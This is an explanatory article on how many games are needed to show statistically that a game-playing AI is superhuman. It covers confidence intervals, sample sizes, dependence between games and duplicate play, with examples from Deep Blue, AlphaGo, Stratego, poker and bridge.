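# How many games does it take to show that an AI is superhuman?

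## What it means to say that an AI plays better than any human

Computer scientists have used games to measure artificial intelligence since the field began. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon both devised chess programs, though Turing's existed only on paper. Games work well for this because the rules stay the same, the result is clear, and many people have spent years getting good at them, which gives a human standard to compare programs with. Programs have since caught up with the strongest human players in one game after another, including chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go, where Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

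Researchers and journalists often call such programs "superhuman". In the strict sense, the word means that an AI would do better than the best humans at a task under stated conditions. This claim covers games that nobody has played yet and people who may never have played the program. A match is evidence for the claim, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much luck the game involves, how many games the two sides played, who the opponents were and what terms they played on.

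### Four claims behind one word

Many people who write "superhuman" mean something other than the strict claim. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term, and the essay *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* lists several possible meanings, from better than the average person to better than everyone. Four meanings are common in reports about games, and each needs different evidence.

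The most modest claim is that the program beat certain people. For example, in April 2025 Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. Ace then improved, and Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports wins over seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, the world No. 26. A reliable record of these matches is enough to prove that Ace won them, but not that it would beat players ranked above Kihara, or even Kihara in a rematch.

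Showing that a program would beat the best living player on average requires a series long enough for luck to even out, and a case that the opponent really is the best. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that plays Stratego, a board wargame in which each player hides the identity of the pieces from the other. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. The case that Niemeijer is the best rests on his titles, his more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player, and the opinion of a veteran of every world championship since 1997.

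Sometimes "superhuman" means only that a program ranks above nearly all of some population, as when DeepMind's AlphaStar rated above 99.8% of ranked players of the video game StarCraft II. Such a test doesn't require a champion, but it does require scores from a large group of people, and the percentage means little unless we know who is in the group. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* gives the example of CheXNet, a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia, which beat three of the four radiologists in its study. Because hardly anyone is a radiologist, that result put it above more than 99% of all people, but one of the four radiologists still did better. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), a scale for rating AI systems, calls a system "Exceptional" if it is at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults and "Superhuman" only if it outperforms every human. It classifies Deep Blue and AlphaGo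 as "Exceptional".

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose to place an AI system along the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults. They note that matching the best score in the sample would be a stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. This is a statistical reason to prefer percentiles, since the maximum depends on one person and a slightly larger sample might have contained somebody better.

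The most demanding claim is that the program plays close to perfectly, which no match against people can show. In *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They then calculated, over the whole game, that an opponent who exploited the strategy perfectly could gain 0.986 mbb/hand against it, where one mbb is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. A program can beat the world champion and still be far from perfect. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* puts Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, at about 2850 on the Elo scale, the usual rating system in chess, and the best engines at about 3700.

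A single study can make more than one of these claims, and careful studies specify which. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in which players move armies across a partly hidden map. They call it superhuman on the basis of four results: first place in every official weekly standing over two months, first place under every rating they recomputed, a winning record against opponents in every rating band, and a significant lead over each of the two strongest humans. The first three compare the agent with a population of players and the fourth compares it with the best individuals, so a reader can accept some and doubt others.

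### What a match measures

A tester gives the result of each game a payoff. In Stratego or chess, this is usually 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. In poker, it is the amount of money won or lost. The expected payoff is the average payoff per game if the same players kept playing forever under the same conditions. Testers can't observe this directly, so they estimate it from the games played. Ataraxos scored 17 points in 20 games against Niemeijer, which gives an estimate of 0.85.

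The expected payoff depends on who is playing and under what conditions. Niemeijer played his 20 games over three weeks, so that he would not tire and could prepare between games. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. With all 20 games in one weekend and no prize money, he might have done worse. The payoff also changes with the opponent. At the 2025 Stratego World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people who attended (95%). This was higher than its score against Niemeijer, but the program need not have improved, because it was facing different people.

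### What chance does to a player who wins 60% of games

Suppose a player has a fixed 60% chance of winning each game against a particular opponent, with no draws. The player's expected payoff is 0.6, but an observer does not know this and sees only a sample, the games that the two actually play. In a 20-game match, the stronger player wins 12 games on average, but loses the match about 13% of the time and ties it about 12% of the time.

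The standard deviation describes how far single results typically fall from their average. For a game with only wins and losses, it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning. Here p is 0.6, so the standard deviation is about 0.49. The standard error is the typical distance between an average measured from a limited number of games and the true average. If the games are independent, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of games. After 20 games it is 0.49/√20, or about 11 percentage points, and after 100 games it is about 5 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

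Games with bigger swings require far more play. Bowling and colleagues take the standard deviation of their form of poker to be about 5 big blinds per hand. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or some 61 million hands. The standard error would still be about 0.0006 big blinds per hand. Even then, a true edge of 0.001 big blinds per hand would be hard to tell from luck, so they chose that figure as their threshold for calling the game essentially solved.

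A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range. Testers compute it so that, if they repeated the study many times, a stated share of the intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true value. A common approximation of the 95% interval is the measured average plus or minus about two standard errors. If our player wins 12 games of 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 81%, so the player could be anything from a clear underdog to a dominant favorite. With 60 wins in 100 games, it runs from about 50% to 70%.

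Suppose the observer decides to call a player better than the opponent only if the player wins at least 15 of the 20 games. If the two players are equal, a given one still reaches 15 wins in about 2% of matches. Such a result is a false positive, which means finding a difference where there is none. A threshold of 14 would raise the false positive rate to almost 6%, just above the 5% that researchers customarily tolerate. But the stricter threshold has low power, which is the probability that a study of a given size detects a real difference of a given size. A player who truly wins 60% of games reaches 15 wins in only about 13% of matches, so a 20-game match would usually miss a real and quite large advantage. Over 100 games, a threshold of 59 wins keeps false positives under 5% and raises the power to about 62%.

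Ataraxos passed such a test easily because its advantage was so much larger. Leaving out the four draws, it won 15 of 16 games. Against an equal player, it would do at least that well 17 times in 65,536, or about 0.026% of the time, which is the figure Sokota and colleagues report. They caution that this calculation treats the games as independent, which they were not, since Niemeijer could study the program and change his play as the series went on.

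### Three ways a true score can mislead

A score can be entirely accurate and still give the wrong idea of how good a program is.

The simplest reason a winning record can be weak evidence is that it contains too few games. The Generals.io agent beat one of the two top humans 189–67 (74%) and the other 32–18 (64%). Straka and colleagues give the lowest win rate that each record supports at 95% confidence, which is 68% for the long series but only 51% for the short one. On the second record alone, the agent could be barely better than its opponent.

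Another cause is unequal conditions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a person and a program may differ: what they perceive, how they act, how much they have practiced, what stored knowledge they can consult, how much computation they use, whether they feel fatigue or fear, and what they know about the world outside the game. For example, OpenAI's agents for the team video game Dota 2 received the health and attack strength of every visible unit at once, while a human has to click on the units one by one. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a human. If they are right, a superhuman claim cannot depend on perfectly equal conditions. Whoever makes the claim has to state the conditions so that others can judge whether the differences matter for their own questions.

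Finally, the opponents may not represent the people whom the claim is about. In 2018 the OpenAI agents beat a team of semi-professionals in the 99th percentile of skill, and later that year they lost to professionals at The International, the biggest Dota 2 event of the year. A thousand more games against the semi-professionals would have given a more precise estimate of the agents' win rate against that team, but would not have helped predict the loss to professionals. Claims about general AI can have the same problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that when these claims leave "human" unspecified, their apparent success can depend on a favorable choice of the people in the comparison.

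Playing more games solves only the first of these problems, and the number needed depends on the claim. In games with a lot of luck, such as poker, testers can use fewer games if they play each deal twice with the sides swapped, or correct the results for chance events whose probabilities they know. They can also stop a match early if they use intervals that allow for repeated checking. Online ladders supply thousands of games against many opponents, but ladder ratings have problems of their own. To deal with unequal conditions, testers have to decide how fast a program may act and what it may see. To deal with unrepresentative opponents, they have to decide whom to invite and how long those players get to look for weaknesses. Evaluators who compare AI systems with people on tasks other than games face the same problems when they collect a human baseline, the measured performance of people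 on the task.

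## How many wins and losses settle a question of skill

The rule of plus or minus two standard errors works well for 60 wins in 100 games, but badly for the short, lopsided records that tend to make headlines. If a program wins all five of its games, its measured win rate is 100%, so the formula √(p(1 − p)) gives a standard deviation of zero and the interval contains only 100%. But five wins are not enough to show that the program will never lose. An exact method avoids this problem for games that end only in a win or a loss.

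### An exact interval for a win–loss record

Suppose that the program has the same chance p of winning every game, and that the games are independent. The probability that it wins exactly k of n games is

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n games are the wins. This is the binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval contains every value of p that would not make the actual record a fluke. To find its lower end, the tester lowers p until the chance of a record at least this good falls to 2.5%. To find the upper end, the tester raises p until the chance of a record at least this bad falls to 2.5%. Statisticians call the result the Clopper–Pearson interval, after the two who published it in 1934. It is slightly cautious, since it contains the true value at least 95% of the time and often more.

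The chance of winning all n games is p^n, so after a clean sweep the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which p^n = 0.025. For two wins out of two, that is the square root of 0.025, or about 0.16. For four wins out of five, the lower end is about 0.28, the value of p at which the chance of winning at least four games, 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵, is 0.025.

| Record | Example | Exact 95% interval for the win rate | Chance that an equal player does at least as well |
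|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | OpenAI Five against OG, the Dota 2 world champions, 2019 | 16% to 100% | 25% |
| 4–1 | AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 28% to 99% | 19% |
| 5–0 | AlphaStar against each of two StarCraft II professionals | 48% to 100% | 3% |
| 32–18 | Generals.io agent against one top human | 49% to 77% | 3% |
| 189–67 | Generals.io agent against the other top human | 68% to 79% | far below 0.1% |
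| 60–0 | AlphaGo's online games, 2016–17 | 94% to 100% | about 1 in 10^18 |

Even a 5–0 sweep does not rule out that the two players are equal. A player has a 1 in 32 chance of winning five straight games against an equal opponent, and since either player could do it, about 6% of five-game matches between equals end in a sweep. No five-game result can therefore meet the customary 5% standard if the tester would have been equally ready to declare either side better. The shortest record that can is six straight wins, which puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the win rate at 54%.

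Long winning streaks support much stronger claims, but they never rule out a future loss. After n wins and no losses, the chance of losing the next game could be as high as about 3.7/n, which is 6% for n = 60. A program would have to win about 370 games in a row to show that it loses fewer than one in a hundred.

The exact method matters even for 50 games. The agent that Straka and colleagues trained beat one opponent 32–18. The two-standard-error approximation puts the lower limit on its win rate just above 50%, but the exact interval starts at 49%. The agent is probably better than that opponent, but whether the series alone proves it depends on the formula.

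### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the value of a draw

Deep Blue's 3.5–2.5 win over Kasparov in May 1997 is perhaps the most famous result in the history of computer games, but statistically it is one of the weakest. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws.

One way to analyze such a match is to ignore the draws and apply the binomial interval to the remaining games. Deep Blue won two of three decisive games, which gives an interval from 9% to 99%. This interval is too wide to tell us much, and it leaves out the draws, which are evidence that the two players are close. If Deep Blue's expected payoff against Kasparov had been 0.9 points per game, it could have drawn at most one game in five on average, because each draw gives up half a point. The chance of three or more draws in six games would then have been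 below 10%. The same argument applies if Kasparov's expected payoff had been 0.9, so the three draws are evidence against a large gap in either direction.

Counting a draw as half a point keeps this information. Deep Blue averaged 0.58 points per game, with a standard error of about 0.15, so it was only about half a standard error above an even score. If two equal players drew half their games, a given side would win a six-game match by 3.5–2.5 or more 39% of the time.

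Adding the 1996 match, which Deep Blue lost 4–2, would double the number of games, but a different machine played those games. Before the rematch, IBM's team improved how the program evaluated positions, added to its endgame databases and hired more grandmasters as advisers. Schaeffer and Plaat note in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that IBM also put the new hardware at twice the speed of the old. The question is the expected payoff of the 1997 machine, which played Kasparov only six times.

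The 1997 match proved that a computer could beat the world champion in a match under tournament conditions, but not that Deep Blue was the better player. Computers are now undoubtedly better at chess than people, but the evidence for that is the enormous strength of later engines.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in their 2016 match, losing only the fourth game. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games, so the match on its own did not rule out that Lee was as good as AlphaGo or better.

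At the turn of 2016–17, an updated version of AlphaGo played online as Master and won 60 games against top professionals without a loss. Luck cannot plausibly explain that record. But the 94% lower limit applies to its average win rate against that mix of opponents at fast time limits, so it does not show how any one of them would have done in a long series at a slower pace. The 60 wins also cannot be added to the 4–1 score, because the program had changed in between.

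### How many games a given edge requires

Testers can also calculate before a match how many games it needs. Suppose a tester wants to check whether a program's win rate differs from 50% and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive, split evenly between wrongly finding the program better and wrongly finding it worse. If the players are equal, the standard error of the win rate over n games is 0.5/√n, so the program must win more than 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n of its games to count as better.

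If the program's true win rate is p, its measured rate will vary around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To clear the threshold 80% of the time, p has to lie 0.84 of these standard errors above it. Solving for n gives

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Games needed for 80% power | Wins needed in that many games |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 | 2,520 |
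| 55% | about 780 | 418 |
| 60% | about 195 | 112 |
| 75% | about 30 | 21 |
| 90% | about 10 | 9 |

When the edge is small, the number of games needed is roughly 2 divided by the square of the edge, so halving the edge quadruples the length of the match. A player who wins 90% of games can show they are better in a small number of games, while one who wins 52% would need thousands. The top human players of most games are close in skill, so championships rarely include enough games to show who is better.

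The formula is an approximation and becomes less accurate for very short matches. With 10 games, 9 wins are necessary, and a player with a true win rate of 90% wins that many only 74% of the time. With 12 games, 10 wins are enough, and the same player reaches that number 89% of the time.

The requirement is also stricter than in the earlier example of 100 games, which tested only whether one named player was better and required 59 wins. Testing whether either player is better requires 61 wins, and the power against a player who wins 60% of games falls from 62% to 46%. Testers should choose between the two tests before the match, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the one that gives the result they want.

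Draws reduce the number of games needed, because a draw's score is close to the average. If half of all games are draws, the variance of a single result is about half as large. Detecting an expected payoff of 0.55 then takes about 390 games rather than 780.

### When one game affects the next

All these calculations assume that the games are independent and that the chance of winning stays the same. Kasparov's matches with Deep Blue violated both assumptions, in opposite directions.

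Kasparov lost the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the loss prompted him to study the program's play and find weaknesses, and he then won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two. The consensus afterwards was that he had grown stronger during the match and would have dominated even more if it had continued. The average score from such a match underestimates how he would have done over the next six games.

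In 1997 the effect was the opposite. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and learned this only the next day. He later wrote that the game "left a scar in my memory" and kept him from concentrating fully in the following games. Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as dejected after the fourth game, in which he had missed at least one win. He lost the sixth in 19 moves after a well-known opening blunder. If he had drawn the second game and the other results had been the same, the match would have ended 3–3. He might well have played better afterwards too, so the single error probably lost him more than half a point.

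The chance of winning also varied from game to game with the color of the pieces and the choice of opening, even apart from Kasparov's state of mind. White moves first and has a small advantage, and in 1997 White won all three decisive games. As Black, Kasparov chose openings he rarely played, hoping to confuse the program.

A match provides less information when its games are not independent. Suppose that something all the games share, such as the human's form that month, gives any two results a correlation of r. The variance of the average result over n games is then 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the games were independent. With r = 0.1, a 20-game match contains only as much information as about 7 independent games, and even a much longer match can't contain more than 1/r = 10 independent games would. To learn more, the tester needs new opponents or new occasions.

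A hidden weakness is a more dangerous kind of dependence, because the first games contain no sign of it. Suppose a program wins nearly every game until its opponent finds a flaw, and then loses nearly every game. If the opponent has a 5% chance of finding the flaw in each game, 77% of five-game matches and 60% of ten-game matches will end before it is found. In those matches the program's record will look excellent, and the exact interval will be narrow and wrong. A binomial calculation cannot correct for this, because it assumes that the chance of winning stays the same from game to game.

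Testers can check for drift by comparing the early games with the late ones. But each side of this comparison has only half the games, so a match barely long enough to measure skill is too short to measure a change in skill. Testers usually learn more by examining how the match was set up and which way any dependence between games is likely to push the score.

### Ataraxos against Niemeijer

The Stratego program Ataraxos is a good test of these methods because the main evidence of its strength is a short match with a single opponent. Its developers published their results in *Nature* on September 30, 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*). Strong Stratego players have to randomize their play, so competent players beat top players more often than they would in chess. Sokota and colleagues chose a series of 20 games partly for this reason, but that is still short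 by the sample-size formula. Without draws, a player would need 15 wins in 20 to pass the two-sided test, and would need a true win rate of about 80% to do so 80% of the time.

Ataraxos's record of 15 wins, one loss and four draws is evidence of greater skill however the draws are counted. If each draw counts as half a point, the average score is 0.85 with a standard error of about 0.06, for a range of roughly 0.72 to 0.98. If the draws are left out, the exact interval for the win rate runs from 70% to nearly 100%. Even if every draw counts as a loss, the interval runs from 51% to 91%, which just excludes an even match.

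The more serious worry is that the games may not have been independent, since Niemeijer could study a program that did not adapt to him. The three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the program, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of the games. Niemeijer's learning should have lowered the program's score over time, so its true edge at the start may have been even larger.

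Ataraxos also drew a new starting arrangement of its pieces at random for each game, which made it harder for Niemeijer to repeat a winning plan. Discouragement could have hurt Niemeijer's play, as it did Kasparov's. But even if the correlation between games was 0.1, which would almost triple the variance, the score would still be more than three standard errors above 0.5. The result is hard to explain unless Ataraxos was better than Niemeijer under those conditions.

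DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon in April 2022, for an exact interval of 71% to 93%. Its opponents met it in one-off games and did not know that they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy. Such games come closer to being independent, but they give opponents no chance to learn and no reason to look for a flaw. The players on the site were also well below the top level. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it. Testers will often need different matches to get independent games and to get a hard test.

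The evidence for the same team's program for Barrage Stratego, a faster version with 8 pieces per side instead of 40, is more mixed. The team played four series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players. The first three series used a version that chose its moves without searching ahead:

| Opponent (world rank) | Version | Wins–losses–draws | Exact 95% interval, draws left out |
|---|---|---|---|
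| Axel Hangg (4) | without search | 29–17–4 | 48% to 77% |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | without search | 36–12–2 | 60% to 86% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | without search | 26–21–3 | 40% to 70% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | with search | 31–14–5 | 53% to 82% |

The four series total 122 wins and 64 losses, and Sokota and colleagues calculate that an equal player would have less than a 0.0013% chance of doing that well. This is strong evidence that the programs beat these players on average, but it combines two versions of the program and three opponents, and the superhuman claim is about the best player. Against Niemeijer, it was not clear that the version without search was the better player. If its true win rate was about 55%, showing that it was better would have taken about 780 games.

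Sokota and colleagues write that the version with search substantially outperformed the one without it. Against Niemeijer, however, the difference between the two series is only about 1.3 standard errors, which luck could easily produce. They also chose him for the second series because he had lost the first by the smallest margin. The player with the closest result in a first round has probably had some good luck and will tend to do worse in the second even if nothing else has changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

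Niemeijer's experience should have had the opposite effect, since he had already played 50 games against a program with the same opening arrangements and a similar style. The fourth series alone supports the claim that the version with search was better than the top-ranked player, with a lower limit of 53%. It would take several hundred more games to establish how much better it was and how much of that advantage came from search.

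## Luck, and playing the same deal twice

On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, the backgammon program BKG 9.8, developed by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1. It was the first program to beat a world champion at a board or card game. But the match lasted only five games, and backgammon players roll dice to move. BKG 9.8 won four of the games and reached 7 points because players can double the stakes during a game.

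Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, went through the games and concluded that Villa was "certainly the better player". The program, BKG 9.8, made at least eight moves that ranged from doubtful to plainly bad, while Villa made no serious errors. Berliner also gave the program the 80 positions in which Villa had a real choice. It picked a different move in 29. One of these was clearly better than Villa's move, seven were clearly worse, and Berliner did not feel able to judge the other 21. Berliner told a reporter in Bishop's *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* that to beat a champion like Villa, "you have to have luck on your side." BKG 9.8 had somewhat better dice, and a lucky turn at the end of the third game saved it from two mistakes that could have been very damaging.

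Berliner thought that a good intermediate player would have about a one in three chance of beating a world-class player in a match to 7 points. According to Berliner (1980), in *Computer Backgammon*, Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had helped with the program, gave BKG 9.8 a 35% to 40% chance before the match. A player equal to Villa would win such a match half the time, only one and a half times as often as a good intermediate player, so the victory is very weak evidence of which one BKG 9.8 was.

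### Why luck makes matches longer

A player's edge is the player's expected payoff per game, measured from an even score. For a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero, the measured edge has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. Solving for the number of games gives

n = (1.96 × standard deviation / edge)²

For 80% power, 2.8 replaces 1.96, which roughly doubles the number of games needed. Because the ratio is squared, doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of games needed to detect the same edge.

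These numbers can get very large in poker. Researchers mostly study heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and players can bet any amount up to all their chips. For *AIVAT* (2017), a paper on correcting poker results for luck, Burch, Schmid and colleagues had a program play a million hands against itself with stacks of 100 big blinds. The standard deviation was about 13 big blinds per hand. An edge of 100 mbb/hand, or a tenth of a big blind, is very large among professionals, but the standard deviation is 130 times as large. For a player who wins 60% of games, the standard deviation is about 5 times the edge.

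| Edge | Hands for the 95% interval just to exclude zero | Hands for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mbb/hand | about 16,000 | about 33,000 |
| 100 mbb/hand | about 65,000 | about 132,000 |
| 50 mbb/hand | about 260,000 | about 530,000 |
| 10 mbb/hand | about 6.5 million | about 13 million |

Human players rarely play enough hands to measure edges like these. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) mentions two well-known challenge matches of 15,000 hands each. If those hands were about as variable as the ones in the simulation, the standard error in each match was about 106 mbb/hand. Doug Polk beat Ben Sulsky by 247 mbb/hand, a little over two standard errors. Dong Kim beat Nick Frame by 139 mbb/hand, which is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily have been luck.

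Davidson, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Baseline*, estimate that telling two players of similar skill apart may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of hands, which could mean hundreds of days of play even for very fast humans. They add that people change how they play over such a long period, so the hands would probably no longer be independent samples of the same contest. Testers therefore have good reason to look for ways to remove some of the luck.

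### How duplicate play works

Bridge players were reducing the luck of the deal long before anyone wrote a poker program. In bridge, two partnerships bid for a contract, which is a promise to take a certain number of the 13 tricks, and then play out the cards. A partnership with strong cards will usually score well even if it plays badly. In a duplicate match between two teams of four, both tables therefore play the same deal, and each team seats one pair North–South at one table and its other pair East–West at the other. Suppose the North–South cards are good enough for a contract of ten tricks. The first team's North–South pair makes the contract and scores 420 points, while the second team's pair falls one trick short with the same cards and loses 50. The first team gains 470 points on the deal, and since both teams held the strong cards once, the gain comes from how the players bid and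 played.

Poker programs can play the same deal twice without teammates because they can erase their memory between the two hands. In the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2017, programs played the same deck order more than once so that each had a turn with the same hands, as *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) explains. A person who has just played against a pair of kings will remember them, so duplicate poker with humans requires teams, as Davidson (2014) points out in *The Baseline Approach to Agent Evaluation*.

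In a match between people and a program, the organizers fix the order of the deck in advance and have each deal played in two rooms at the same time. The program plays one human in the first room and that human's partner in the second. In the second room, the program receives the private cards that the human holds in the first, and the partner receives the program's. The shared cards are the same in both rooms, and the organizers average the two results.

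In an example from Ganzfried, one human has a pair of aces against the program's kings and wins $5,000, which on its own looks like a success. In the other room, the human's partner has the kings and loses $10,000 to the program's aces. Each side held the aces once, and the two humans lost $5,000 between them, so the better estimate is that the program outplayed them.

This method scores pairs of people, so it does not measure each person's skill. It also becomes harder to run with more players. For a six-player table, covering every possible seating would take 720 players per team. An event run by the International Federation of Poker used six per team instead, but Davidson and colleagues report that it still needed 432 pre-shuffled decks to play 72 hands at each of its six final tables. When somebody turned over a card too early at one table, the organizers had to remove that hand from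 the results at all six.

### How much mirroring saves

Let X be the program's result on a hand and Y its result on the mirrored hand, both with standard deviation σ. Let r be the correlation between them. If r is negative, the program tends to lose on one hand when it wins on the other, as one would expect if the cards decide much of the result. The variance of the average of the two results is

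Var[(X + Y) / 2] = (σ² + σ² + 2rσ²) / 4 = (σ² / 2) × (1 + r)

The average of two unrelated hands has variance σ²/2. Mirroring multiplies that variance by 1 + r, where r is the correlation between the two results in a pair, and it multiplies the number of hands needed for a given precision by the same factor. With r = −0.2, 65,000 hands become 52,000, and with r = −0.5 they become 32,500. Mirroring would cancel the luck completely if r were −1 and would have no effect if r were zero. The tester has to calculate the standard error from the averages of the pairs, because the two hands in a pair are not independent.

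In poker, r is well short of −1 because the players in the two rooms can play the same cards differently. Suppose the program raises with a pair of kings in one room, the human calls, and the two play for a large pot. In the other room, the human with the kings bets less and the program folds. The two results differ so much in size that they hardly cancel.

Luck after the deal causes similar trouble. If both players in one room put in all their chips before the shared cards appear, the last card may be worth hundreds of big blinds, but it has no effect in the other room if the hand there ended early. Backgammon would be even harder to mirror, because after a few moves the two boards would look different, and a roll that wins one game might be useless in the other. Good poker players also have to bluff at random, so part of the result depends on which hands they happened to bluff with. Duplicate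 play doesn't correct for this kind of luck, but AIVAT, the method of Burch and colleagues, does when the tester knows the program's strategy.

In chess, the colors and the opening can favor one side, so testers commonly have two programs play each opening twice, with the colors reversed for the second game. If the opening favors White, each program benefits once. The same formula gives the reduction in the number of games needed.

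### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

Researchers first used duplicate play against professionals in the fixed-bet form of poker. In 2007 Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta, played four duplicate matches of 500 hands, winning one, tying one and losing two. A stronger version faced six professionals in 2008, winning three matches, tying one and losing two. Both scores are weak evidence of who was better because each match had so few hands.

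The first match against top professionals in no-limit hold'em was much longer. In April and May 2015, Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico played 80,000 hands in a Pittsburgh casino, 20,000 against each of Polk, Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, four of the best heads-up players in the world. Polk and Les held mirrored cards, as did Kim and Li, with one player from each pair in each room.

The humans won 732,713 chips with a big blind of 100, or about 92 mbb/hand. Carnegie Mellon's own announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a statistical tie. The poker press was less sure, and Card Player's *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot* put that phrase in quotation marks. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans" that was significant at the 90% level but not at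 95%. Burch and colleagues placed it on the edge of significance and noted that professionals consider such a margin huge.

"Tie" is the wrong word for this result. If Ganzfried's two levels refer to a two-sided test, the standard error was between 47 and 56 mbb/hand, and the 95% confidence interval for the humans' edge ran from just below zero to somewhere between 180 and 200 mbb/hand. That range includes a narrow advantage for Claudico, but nearly all of it favors the humans, and much of it would be a heavy defeat for the program. A one-sided test of whether the humans were better would have met the 5% standard. The match was too short to detect an edge of this size reliably. If the humans' true edge was exactly the 92 mbb/hand they recorded, 80,000 hands would have produced a significant result only about half the time or less, and an 80% chance of one would have taken roughly 160,000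 to 230,000 hands.

The individual scores are harder to interpret. The Robot Report lists Li as ahead by 529,033 chips, Polk by 213,671 and Kim by 70,491, with Les behind by 80,482. The gap between Polk and Les doesn't show that Polk played much better, because the two held opposite cards, so any good run of cards for Polk was a bad run for Les. Their combined gain of about 133,000 chips is the fairer measure of how they did against Claudico. Kim and Li together won about 600,000.

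The result also depended on when the match ended. A reader's comment on Slashdot's *Poker Pros Win Against AI, But Experts Peg Match As Statistical Draw* quotes a halfway report that put the humans ahead by 626,892 chips and described a lead of around 600,000 as significant. If those figures are right, the humans' lead was significant after 40,000 hands but not at the end of the match. Their edge fell from about 157 mbb/hand in the first half to about 26 in the second. Luck could explain a drop of that size. Claudico had also changed, because its developers removed its very large bets partway through after deciding that it was bluffing with the wrong hands, so the final score is an average over two versions of the program.

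### Libratus

In January 2017, Carnegie Mellon tried again in the same casino with a new program, Libratus. Four professionals played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days, again in mirrored pairs, and this time the program won by 147 mbb/hand. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes the match as the first time an AI defeated top professionals at the game. It reports a statistical significance of 99.98%, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/hand and a 95% interval from roughly 70 to 225.

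*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that this match was 50% longer than Claudico's. The extra hands reduced the standard error by less than a fifth, and most of the difference in significance came from the bigger margin. If Libratus had won by 147 mbb/hand over only 80,000 hands, the result would still have been about three standard errors from zero. The extra hands would have mattered more in 2015, because the humans would have passed the 95% test if they had kept up their margin against Claudico for 120,000 hands.

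Carnegie Mellon University reports that Libratus beat each of the four players individually. Kim lost the least, but that doesn't show he was the strongest. According to *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), a paper on a later poker program, the variance was too high to compare the individual humans statistically. Twenty days of play were enough to test whether the program was better than these professionals as a group, but not to rank them.

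### NooK and the missing half of bridge

In 2022, the French company NukkAI used a different kind of duplicate play to test its bridge program, NooK, in Paris. The test involved eight world champions and 800 deals, split into 80 sets of 10. According to Imperial College London's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, each champion played against two robot opponents, and NooK then played the same cards against the same robots. The score was the difference between the champion's result and NooK's.

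Here the cards help or hurt both sides alike, so the correlation r between the human's result and the program's is positive, and subtracting one result from the other removes the shared luck. The reduction in games needed is the same as in poker, with the sign of r reversed. NooK won 67 of the 80 sets, according to ZME Science (2022). If the sets were independent, the exact 95% interval for its share of sets won is 74% to 91%, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the result.

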